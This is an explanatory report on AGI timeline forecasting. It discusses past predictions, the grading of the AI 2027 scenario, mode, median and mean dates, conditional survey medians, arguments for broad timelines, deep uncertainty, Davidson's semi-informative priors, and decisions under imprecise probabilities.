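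In a field that changes this quickly, a forecaster who never revised would be more worrying than one who did. Forecasters help readers by explaining each revision, as the AI Futures Project does, because readers can then tell whether it came from new evidence about AI or from rethinking the definition or the model.

### The record of past predictions

People usually distrust AGI forecasts because such forecasts have been wrong since the 1950s. In 1965, Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The best-known study of such predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), drew on 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

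A cynical explanation for predicting AGI in 20 years is that the date is close enough to interest people but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. If forecasters had always said "in 20 years", they would have named 1990 in 1970 and 2010 in 1990, without learning anything from the years in between.

The pattern is somewhat less striking than it sounds. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who were asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing also gave a median of 20 years, and their answers varied widely. With that much variation, about 21% of answers should fall between 15 and 25 years even if people don't favor that range. The share in Armstrong and Sotala's sample is higher, at over a third, but the sample is small and covers about six decades. Armstrong and Sotala also had to turn vague statements into single dates, and written predictions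 are probably not typical.

Katja Grace later found a mistake in another of Armstrong and Sotala's results, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. They agreed that they had misread a spreadsheet column as recording whether people were experts, when it recorded how people arrived at their predictions. The mistake doesn't affect the 15-to-25-year pattern, but people often cite the two findings together as proof that expertise is useless here.

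It isn't always a mistake for forecasts to keep putting AGI the same number of years away. If AGI depended on a discovery that was equally likely in any year, the right forecast would stay the same number of years away until somebody made the discovery. But many of the old forecasters were confident about dates that have passed, and that does count against them.

#### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains some predictions specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

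In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the preliminary estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would move that period to between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028.

This is a fairly good result for such a detailed scenario, but two of the scenario's own authors calculated it, and it depends on how they combined the predictions. They averaged by category to get 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this a worse indicator.

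The grade also depends on what they measure. By November, the same team thought that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, while Naam's data from inside OpenAI show AI falling further behind the scenario on real tasks. All three comparisons can be accurate, because a scenario can overestimate the speed of some changes and underestimate that of others. None of them shows whether automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, which is the scenario's most important claim.

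### Why nobody can check whether AGI forecasters are calibrated

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this because they make thousands of forecasts and soon find out what happened. On any one definition, AGI will arrive only once, if it arrives at all. Even if a thousand people forecast it, their forecasts all depend on the same event, so the outcome gives only one test of calibration.

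It is too early for most of the forecasts to have been proved wrong. In Müller and Bostrom's surveys, for example, the experts' median answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, as the surveys defined it, by 2022. If it had not arrived by then, that would match what the experts considered 90% likely, so it would be almost no evidence of whether 10% was the right number.

The forecasts that have already failed are also a biased sample. Until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong, so the list of failures would look much the same whether AGI was two years away or a hundred. If it arrives in 2029, forecasts of 2060 will have been wrong too, and the early failures will look less foolish than they do now.

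Researchers can instead test forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, such as benchmark scores, company revenue or next year's time horizon. This gives some evidence of who understands the field, though someone who predicts next year's benchmarks well could still be poor at judging what AI systems lack. Rapid progress can also make these shorter-term forecasts hard to score. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, but METR could reliably measure only up to 16 hours, even with the larger set of tasks it introduced two weeks after her forecast. Scoring her forecast properly would require longer tasks, and METR found in January that new tasks can change the measured horizons of models it has already tested.

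## Stating an arrival date as a probability distribution

Nobody can check yet whether AGI forecasters are well calibrated, so it helps to see everything a forecaster believes about the date. A forecaster's *arrival distribution* is the probability they give to each possible year and to "never". Published distributions nearly always peak in the next few years and have a tail that extends for decades.

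### Why the tail is on the late side

If AGI doesn't exist yet, a forecast that it will arrive in four years can be at most four years too late, but it could be fifty years too early. Errors in the inputs also multiply. Suppose someone thinks AGI is four years away because it needs six more doublings of some measure, at eight months each. If each of those numbers could be half or twice as large, the answer could be anything from 3 × 4 = 12 months to 12 × 16 = 192 months. Those extremes are three years earlier and 12 years later than the central estimate.

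People sum up such a distribution with one of three numbers. The *mode* is the likeliest year, the *median* is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, and the *mean* is the average of all the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. In a symmetrical distribution with one peak, all three fall on the same date. In a lognormal distribution, which has the typical shape of these forecasts, they come apart. If the median is *m* years away and σ measures the spread:

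- mode = m × e^(−σ²)
- mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

For a median of 10 years, this gives:

| Spread (σ) | 80% interval | Mode | Mean | Chance of AGI by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 to 19 years | 7.8 years | 11.3 years | 31% |
| 1 | 2.8 to 36 years | 3.7 years | 16.5 years | 16% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 68 years | 1.1 years | 30.8 years | 7% |

All three forecasters give a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. The least certain of them puts the most likely date earliest, about a year away, but gives only a 7% chance of AGI by then. An early "most likely year" may therefore reflect wide uncertainty, though most listeners would take it as a sign of confidence.

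### The mean and "never"

A forecaster who gives any probability to AGI never arriving has no mean arrival date, because "never" isn't a date that they can average with the others. If they treat it as infinitely late, the mean is infinite too. Such a forecaster can't be giving a mean when they say "I have a two-year timeline", although *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* describes an earlier assumption that people who say this are doing so.

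Even a small tail can dominate the mean. The invented forecaster at the start of this report gave 10% by the end of 2028, 30% by 2031, 50% by 2035, 75% by 2045 and 90% by 2060. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates, the mean depends on what happens to the last 10%:

| If AGI hasn't arrived by 2060, it arrives | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| In 2100, on average | About 2044 | 2035 |
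| In 2200, on average | About 2054 | 2035 |
| In 3000, on average | About 2134 | 2035 |
| Never | None | 2035 |

Hardly anyone has a considered opinion about whether AGI is likelier in 2200 or 3000, but moving the last 10% of the probability from 2200 to 3000 raises the mean by 80 years. It doesn't change the median. A forecaster lacks a median date only if they think AGI will more likely than not never arrive, and even then they can give an earlier percentile, such as the date by which they see a 25% chance of arrival.

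A mean can still be calculated by averaging only over the cases in which AGI arrives. This *conditional mean* can mislead, because it can move earlier when a forecaster becomes more doubtful that AGI will ever arrive. If the forecaster in the table first places the last 10% of their probability around 2100 and then moves it to "never", their conditional mean shifts from 2044 to late 2037.

The post's writer guesses that most people mean the median when they give a timeline. A reader replied that they usually think of the mode, which tends to make timelines sound shorter. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore report different timelines, so it helps to ask whether someone is giving the median or the mode.

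### One forecaster's distribution

A real example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top human experts, which Ord reported in the Forethought essay in March 2026. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, so it extended much further after the median than before it. The distribution peaked in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%.

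Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential term. Kokotajlo's numbers implied a 28% chance during the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. So the most likely year was in the current term, but the most likely term was the next one. The mode, unlike the median, depends on how long the periods are.

People can use these numbers to make claims that sound opposed but are consistent. Someone worried about AI could say there was more than a one-in-four chance of it arriving under the current president, while someone less worried could say it would probably not arrive until after he left office. Ord suspects that a substantial part of the public disagreement about timelines is of this kind.

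He thinks a policymaker who understood the distribution would sum it up as having "no idea when it will happen", and he prefers that summary to "four years". But it understates what Kokotajlo believed, since he put 63% of the probability in two presidential terms. The forecast has since become far more concentrated. In November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave probabilities of 35% to 65% that AI of much the same standard would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Even the highest of these leaves about a one-in-three chance that such AI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

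### How a scenario became a prediction

The best-known case of confusing a mode with a median involves *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Many readers took the title as the authors' prediction of when superintelligence would arrive.

The *AI 2027* scenario is set earlier than its co-authors' median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which one of them wrote when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. They left the scenario in 2027 because that was still his mode, or single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other co-authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post's author suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, which implies roughly a 20% chance of progress at least that fast.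 As the table of spreads shows, there can be only a 20% chance that AGI arrives by the end of the most likely year.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. He also says that a vague story is more likely to come true, but that readers learn more from specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones. Any story as detailed as *AI 2027* would almost certainly be wrong in places, whatever year the team had chosen.

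Journalists then reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists mistakes in articles from the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a newer number of a different kind, and several mistook the default date on the project's website, which used Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's view.

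Kokotajlo did move his date, but by less than that comparison suggests. His median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. If "2028" means the middle of the year, that is a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from the mode, in the middle of 2027, gives three and a half years, but the extra year comes entirely from comparing a mode with a median.

The newer number in some of the articles was the date the project's model produces when every input is set to its median, not the median date across all the model's runs, and the two can differ. Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, and each takes a random, exponentially distributed time that averages 10 years. The median wait for each is 6.93 years, so setting both inputs to their medians gives a total of 13.9 years. But the median of the total is 16.8 years, because one very long wait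 is enough to make the total long.

The authors are partly to blame for the confusion about what 2027 meant. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) called its scenario "one of many possible futures", but also called it the authors' best guess and said that their goal was predictive accuracy. The AI Futures Project admits that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the scenario's introduction explaining that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

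Ord worries about how people will react when a named year passes and nothing has happened. Academics may hope that people will interpret the year as a median, but he thinks most people treat it as the moment when they can start complaining. The scenario's November 2026 update complicates this by making a stronger claim than the original, even though its title, which describes the intelligence explosion as looking likely "in 2027 after all", sounds like a return to the original forecast. The 2025 forecast had 2027 as the most likely single year for a superhuman AI researcher to arrive, while the update considers arrival that year more likely than not. If none arrives in 2027, that will count against the 2026 forecast much more than against the scenario.

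### From "if it arrives" to an overall date

A median arrival date may also be conditional on AGI arriving at all. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The often-quoted median of 2050 assumes that this happens before 2100, as do the 25% point of 2039 and the 75% point of 2065.

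To get the overall chance for any year, multiply the conditional chance by 80%:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is 40%, so the experts think AGI probably won't have arrived by their own "median" date. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80 = 62.5%, halfway between the points for 2050 and 2065. A straight line between them gives:

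2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 2057.5

So the unconditional median is about 2057. The condition has a larger effect on later dates. By the same method, the overall chance doesn't reach 75% until about 2091, 26 years after the conditional date. The superforecasters' median of 2047 needs the same correction, because they put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 80%.

This puts the panel further from the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, who gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Their date doesn't assume that such machines will ever exist, so the gap between the two groups is closer to fifteen years than the eight that a simple comparison suggests.

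The figure of 2057 is rough. The straight line probably makes it slightly late, since the experts gave less probability per year to later dates. A bigger problem is that the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the expert with the middle answer to one question needn't be the expert with the middle answer to the other. Here are two invented panels of three people:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
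|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel A** | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| **Panel B** | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| | 40% | 30% | 12% |

In both panels, the medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median overall chance is 24% in panel A and 48% in panel B. The institute could avoid this discrepancy by calculating each expert's overall chance first and then taking the median.

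### When the target itself is uncertain

A distribution can also be wide because nobody has defined the event it describes. Suppose someone asks a forecaster when AGI will arrive, and the forecaster gives equal weight to two definitions the person might have in mind. Under the looser definition, the forecaster's distribution has a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the mean) of 5 years. Under the stricter one, the mean is 2048 and the standard deviation is 12 years. Both distributions exclude the possibility that AGI never arrives, since including it would make the means undefined.

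The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits into two parts. One is the average uncertainty within each definition, and the other comes from the gap between their means, each of which is 8 years from the overall mean of 2040:

- within the definitions: (5² + 12²) / 2 = 84.5
- between the definitions: 8² = 64
- total: 148.5

The total standard deviation is √148.5 ≈ 12.2 years. About 43% of the variance (64 / 148.5) comes from not knowing which definition the speaker means.

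The speaker can remove that 43% by saying which definition they mean, but no discovery about AI can remove it. Combining the definitions also hides how confident the forecaster is. The combined spread of 12.2 years is almost the same as the 12 years for the stricter definition alone, so a listener can't tell that the forecaster is fairly confident about the date for the looser one. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the chance of AGI by 2040 is about 95% on the looser definition and 25% on the stricter. The combined figure of 60% is badly wrong for anyone who cares about either. It's better to give a separate forecast for each definition and let the listener choose.

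### The argument for broad timelines

Most people who need a date won't build their own model of AI progress, so they have to decide what to believe when specialists disagree. In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that they should have *broad* timelines, meaning a distribution that spans a wide range of years, rather than short or long ones.

His main reason is that very smart and well-informed people still disagree. Someone with a narrow distribution would have to be almost sure that the peers who disagree with them don't see the matter more clearly, but between equals, the other person sees it more clearly half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb. He adds that many of the experts also have wide distributions. In the research group Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, every 80%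 interval was at least 50 years wide.

Ord's own forecast for transformative AI is very broad. Its median is 2038, and its 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after March 2026, or from about 2029 to 2126. That leaves a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2126 or never.

Averaging the views of people who disagree produces a wide distribution. If one expert gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 5%, someone who trusts them equally would average these to 32.5%, leaving plenty of probability for later decades. Whether people should form their views this way depends on who the experts are and what they are forecasting.

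#### Experts who share their evidence

Many well-known forecasters talk to each other and read the same reports. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the people most worried about AI a "small world", and notes that two of the most prominent, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Much of their recent alarm is based on METR's report about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so few of the people who changed their forecasts can have checked it.

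Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have changed their median dates in response to both arguments and the views of people around them. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. In 2024, Lifland moved his from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. A few years earlier, he had leaned toward longer timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety are more likely to expect AI soon.

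Statisticians can estimate how much this matters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters

If the errors of 20 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the group is equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9 independent forecasters. Agreement among all 20 is then about as much evidence as agreement between two independent forecasters.

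Averaging forecasts with equal weight for each person can count the same evidence many times. Suppose ten people in one circle give a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, all because of the same report, and one outsider gives 5%. Weighting the people equally gives 55%, while weighting the two sources of evidence equally gives 32.5%. But this objection doesn't support a narrow distribution. Experts who share their evidence will tend to agree more than they should, so their disagreement probably understates how uncertain everyone ought to be. The objection affects where Ord's distribution should be centred more than how wide it should be.

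#### Experts who answer different questions

Some of the disagreement that Ord relies on comes from forecasters defining the goal differently. He quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI resembling a country of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". As an example of long timelines, he cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work is 2045. AI could meet Amodei's standard years before it automated all remote work, so the two dates are partly compatible. Anyone who builds a distribution from such forecasts repeats the mistake of mixing two definitions.

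Ord has a better comparison, of three people's answers to the same question. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians differed greatly, although their distributions had the same skewed shape and overlapped a lot. In the AI Impacts data, too, roughly three-quarters of the variation was between people who had read the same wording. Fixing the definition should therefore narrow the distribution, but it would still be wide.

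The disagreement has also continued despite the recent evidence. Naam published his doubts about benchmarks after METR's report on Anthropic. thezvi, who broadly agrees with the alarmed forecasters, wrote that it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

#### An average of two stories

A wide distribution may also be an average of models that are each quite narrow. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models. In one, automated research soon leads to AGI, with a 90% chance that it arrives by the end of 2031. In the other, AI lacks something that will take decades to find, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2039 is 10%.

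The combined chance that AGI arrives is between 45% and 50% by the end of 2031, and between 50% and 55% by the end of 2039. The median therefore falls between 2032 and 2039. Yet the chance that AGI arrives in those eight years is at most 10%, because neither picture makes it likely then. Somebody who heard only the median, or an 80% interval with the median in the middle, would prepare for AGI to arrive in years when it is unlikely to.

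The average is still the right number for a bet on whether AGI arrives by a given year. Unlike two definitions of AGI, the two pictures are rival claims about the world, so a forecaster who doesn't know which is true has to allow for both. But the average doesn't show how quickly the forecast could change. If automated research hasn't sped up much by 2029, the first picture will look doubtful, and the forecast should lose most of the probability it gave to early dates. Forecasters can show this by publishing each picture's forecast and weight alongside the average. It is harder to say whether they can choose those weights sensibly.

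A more limited version of Ord's argument survives these objections. Lasting disagreement is a good reason for someone without special knowledge to avoid a narrow forecast, provided that they first settle on a definition of AGI and don't treat the opinions of people in the same circle as independent evidence. But disagreement doesn't show that the forecast should span anything like a century. Whether it should depends on how much probability a person gives to AI progress stalling for a very long time, and a survey of today's experts is weak evidence about that.

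### Rewriting a vague forecast

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis forecast that AGI was two to three years away. The previous December, according to Tom's Guide, he had said five to ten years. He attached no probability to the October forecast, so a listener can't tell whether it is his median, his mode or just a date he finds plausible. A forecaster with a similar view could put it as follows, using invented probabilities.

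> This forecast, made in October 2026, is for the public release of a single AI system that scores above the median adult on all ten mental faculties in Google DeepMind's proposed tests, with an independent organisation running the tests. If no law or agreement halts the training of stronger models for six months or more, the chance that this has happened is 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029, 75% by the end of 2035 and 90% by the end of 2060. The remaining 10% includes a 4% chance that it never happens. There is a 25% chance of such a halt before the end of 2029, and if one occurs, the chance of the release by then falls to 20%.

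The forecast specifies the event and who will judge it. It also includes the date it was made, several percentiles, a separate probability for "never", and the condition it assumes, along with how likely that condition is to fail. Readers can use these numbers to calculate the overall chance by the end of 2029, which is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% = 42.5%. "Two to three years" is the forecaster's median only if nothing halts the research, and their unconditional median is somewhat later.

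A critic can now make specific objections. They might argue that a system could pass all ten tests and still be unable to hold down a job, or that a halt is much less likely than 25%. If 2029 ends without such a system and nothing has halted the research, that will be only weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecaster had given the system a 50% chance of arriving by then.

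## Deep uncertainty and planning without one agreed distribution

The rewritten forecast in the previous section gives precise probabilities, including a 4% chance that the system never appears. It is hard to justify 4% rather than 1% or 15%, because forecasters disagree about how to calculate such probabilities as well as about the results.

### What makes uncertainty deep

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. A fire insurer faces risk, because it can't tell which houses will burn down but can work out a price from records of thousands of similar houses. Someone who starts a new kind of business faces uncertainty, because there are no similar cases to count. John Maynard Keynes argued in the same year, in *A Treatise on Probability*, that people can't express some probabilities as numbers or even compare them. If the barometer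 is high but the clouds are black, a walker may have no grounds for calling rain more likely, less likely or just as likely as not. In 1937 Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know" such things as the price of copper in twenty years' time or how soon a new invention will become obsolete.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes turned this idea into a practical one in a 2003 book for RAND, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They call uncertainty *deep* when analysts don't know, or the people making a decision can't agree on, one or more of these:

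- which model describes how the system works
- what probabilities to give the unknown quantities in that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, uses a stronger definition. It describes deep uncertainty as a state in which even the range of possibilities is unknown, and says more data can't resolve it. That seems too strong for AI, since data has settled some recently disputed questions, such as whether a model could soon learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do.

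Uncertainty is deep when well-informed people disagree about which distribution to use, and a distribution can be wide without any such disagreement. For example, the 80% interval for when a radioactive atom with a half-life of 50 years will decay runs from about 8 to 166 years. Physicists agree on the model and the half-life, so they would all give the same interval and the same price for a bet. Toby Ord's interval for transformative AI is narrower, at 3 to 100 years, but other well-informed people would give quite different ones.

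### Whether the date of AGI qualifies

Forecasters disagree about the model. Sarma and colleagues describe a few typical positions. People who think current methods need only small improvements expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think it needs a new architecture expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. There are no resolved cases to show whose model works best.

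Decision-makers also disagree about values. A government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against the benefits of innovation differently, and so choose different policies.

The lack of a shared way to settle a question is a better test of deep uncertainty than disagreement alone, since some people disagree even about the shape of the Earth. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AGI forecasting may be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which practitioners have no common standard for what counts as evidence. For example, one forecaster may see success on a new benchmark as progress towards AGI, while another sees it as proof that the benchmark was easier than it looked, so more results of the same kind won't resolve their disagreement.

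Some related questions, such as how much computing power will be available next year, are much less uncertain than the date of AGI. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and predictions of a specific year as weak ones. People can also learn who is good at short-term forecasts. In an experiment between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts of benchmark scores with the results. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both expected too little progress at first. By the second year the researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on the date of AGI, so it seems fair to call that date deeply uncertain.

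### Seventy years without AGI

One way around the disagreement is to ignore nearly everything people disagree about. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had heard only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had built AGI. It defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

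In the simplest version, each year is one attempt, with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose that in 1956 the person put the chance of success in the first year at 1/*m*. Each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, so the chance falls. Davidson's usual assumption about how firmly the person held their first guess makes it 1/(*m* + *N*) after *N* failed years. The chance that the next year also fails is then

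1 − 1/(m + N) = (m + N − 1) / (m + N)

To get the chance that *k* more years all fail, multiply the chances for each year. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (m + N − 1) / (m + N + k − 1). The chance of AGI within those *k* years is whatever remains:

k / (m + N + k − 1)

By 2026, 70 years had passed. For the next ten years, the formula gives these results:

| Chance in the first year | Chance in 1957–1966, as seen at the start | Chance in the ten years after 2026 |
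|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The top row is Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for somebody who knows nothing about the chance of success. Davidson rejects it for AGI because it implies a 91% chance that such an ambitious project would succeed in its first decade, which hardly anyone should have believed. The lower rows also depend on the starting guess. Seventy years of failure cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72 in the top row, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 in the bottom one, because someone who already expected a long wait learns little from those failures. Davidson concludes that a very low forecast has to come mainly from the belief, held before anyone had tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

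#### Choosing the starting guess

Davidson picks *m* by comparing AGI with other developments. He lists 11 goals that serious scientific fields achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and allows for the failures that such lists leave out. He also considers how often a technology has transformed work and society, which suggests a chance of less than 1/130 a year, and how often mathematicians solve a notable conjecture, which suggests a chance of about 1/170 a year. He calls all these arguments fairly weak. His preferred range for the chance of AGI in the first year is 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

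The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Research effort and computing power have grown quickly, so if each attempt is a fixed percentage increase in one of them, the near future contains many more attempts than if each attempt is a year. These are Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036, as he saw them in 2021:

| One attempt is | Low starting guess | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
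|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A percentage increase in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A percentage increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

In "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines", Tom Davidson combines several versions of his prior, allows some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimates about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18% for 2036. He acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition.

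A comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, calls the method useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success could help estimate the chances of later ones. This is a fair description of how research works, but Davidson answers that the model doesn't have to be literally true. He tried another model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, which makes early success much less likely. After a few decades, the two models' yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of each other. But he tested only a few such models and calls the argument inconclusive.

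A more serious limitation is that the yearly version uses only elapsed time. For someone who started at 1/300, it would have lowered the chance of AGI within ten years from 2.7% to 2.6% between 2020 and 2026, while most forecasters moved their dates much earlier. Davidson intended his result as a starting point that people would then update on other evidence, such as what AI can do, but this brings back the disagreement about what the evidence shows.

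The method also requires agreement that the attempts have failed. Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues think that current models already have general intelligence, so they would reject the input of 70 failures and have no use for the formula. Davidson adds that his comparisons are too rough to reflect a small change in the definition of AGI, although such changes can move other forecasts by years.

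### Using a range of probabilities

Davidson averages his versions into one number. Someone who can't defend the weights could instead keep the whole range. This is an *imprecise probability*, a set or range of probabilities that represents what a person believes. A range can be read as betting prices. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2032 a probability of 10% to 50%. They would pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then, and would sell the same ticket for $50 or more. At prices in between, they have no settled preference.

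The forecaster has fixed the definition of AGI, and the range covers rival views of how AI will develop. Supervaluation gives a similar range for a vague definition, but that range comes from the different things a word could mean.

To see how such a person can choose, suppose that AGI by 2032 would do 100 units of harm to an unprepared country. A small programme costs 5 units and prevents 60% of the harm, while a large one costs 20 and prevents all of it. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance of AGI by 2032, the expected cost of doing nothing is 100*p*, the small programme's is 5 + 40*p*, and the large one's is 20.

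| | If the chance is 10% | If the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 50 |
| Small programme | 9 | 25 |
| Large programme | 20 | 20 |

The small programme costs less than doing nothing whenever the chance is above 8.3%, so it is better than doing nothing across the whole range. The country can therefore rule out doing nothing without agreeing on a probability. It can't choose between the small and large programmes this way, because the large one is better only if the chance is above 37.5%.

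It then needs a further rule. If it picks the option whose worst expected cost is lowest, it chooses the large programme (20 against 25). It could instead minimise the greatest *regret*, which is how much more an option is expected to cost than the best one available. The small programme's greatest regret is 25 − 20 = 5, when the chance is 50%, and the large programme's is 20 − 9 = 11, when the chance is 10%. It would then choose the small programme. Both rules are reasonable, so using a range can shift the argument from which probability is right to which rule to use.

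### Objections to ranges

The philosopher Adam Elga objected in 2010 that someone who uses a range of probabilities can pass up a guaranteed profit. He used a pair of bets, which can be adapted to the range of 10% to 50%. One bet wins $20 if AGI doesn't arrive by 2032 and loses $40 if it does. The other wins $50 if AGI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $10. Anyone with a single probability would want at least one of them, because the first is worth taking below 33% and the second above 17%. A person with the range could refuse the first because the chance might be 50% and the second because it might be 10%, and so miss the certain gain.

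A defender can reply that someone who knows both bets are coming should judge them as a pair. That secures the $10, but it also means that refusing the first bet affects whether they may refuse the second, even though they learned nothing new about AGI by refusing.

A range can also get wider when a person learns something. Suppose a company has an unreleased system, and the chance that it meets some definition of AGI is between 10% and 50%. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. A trustworthy insider who has seen the coin and tested the system says only that either the coin is heads and the system is AGI, or the coin is tails and it isn't. The chance of heads was exactly 50%, but now it equals the chance that the system is AGI, which is anywhere from 10% to 50%. Statisticians call this *dilation*. Some philosophers think it shows that something has gone wrong, since a true report has made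 the person less sure about a fair coin. Others find it reasonable because the coin's result now depends on a question that the person knows little about.

For forecasts of AGI, the choice of end points is probably the more serious problem. People who use a range because they can't justify one exact number still have to justify both ends of it. If the top of the range in the example were 70% instead of 50%, the small programme's greatest regret would be 13, and the large programme would be the better choice under the regret rule. The forecaster could leave the ends vague and check which choices would change if they moved. In the example, the choice under the regret rule changes only if the top goes above 65%, so it doesn't depend on whether the top is 45% or 55%.

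#### Whether every action reveals a probability

A Bayesian, who represents belief with a single set of probabilities, may say that all this is an evasion, because the country has to choose a policy in the end. If it does nothing about AGI, it is acting as though the chance of AGI by 2032 is below 8.3%, whatever range it announces. Leonard Savage formalised this argument in 1954 by proving that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions behaves as though they had one probability for each event and were maximising expected value.

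One of those conditions is that the person can rank every pair of options, which a believer in ranges denies. A single action also reveals very little about the probability behind it. Choosing the small programme is consistent with any probability from 8.3% to 37.5%, or with a much higher one if the country cares less about the harm than the example assumes, so nobody could infer "23%" from that choice.

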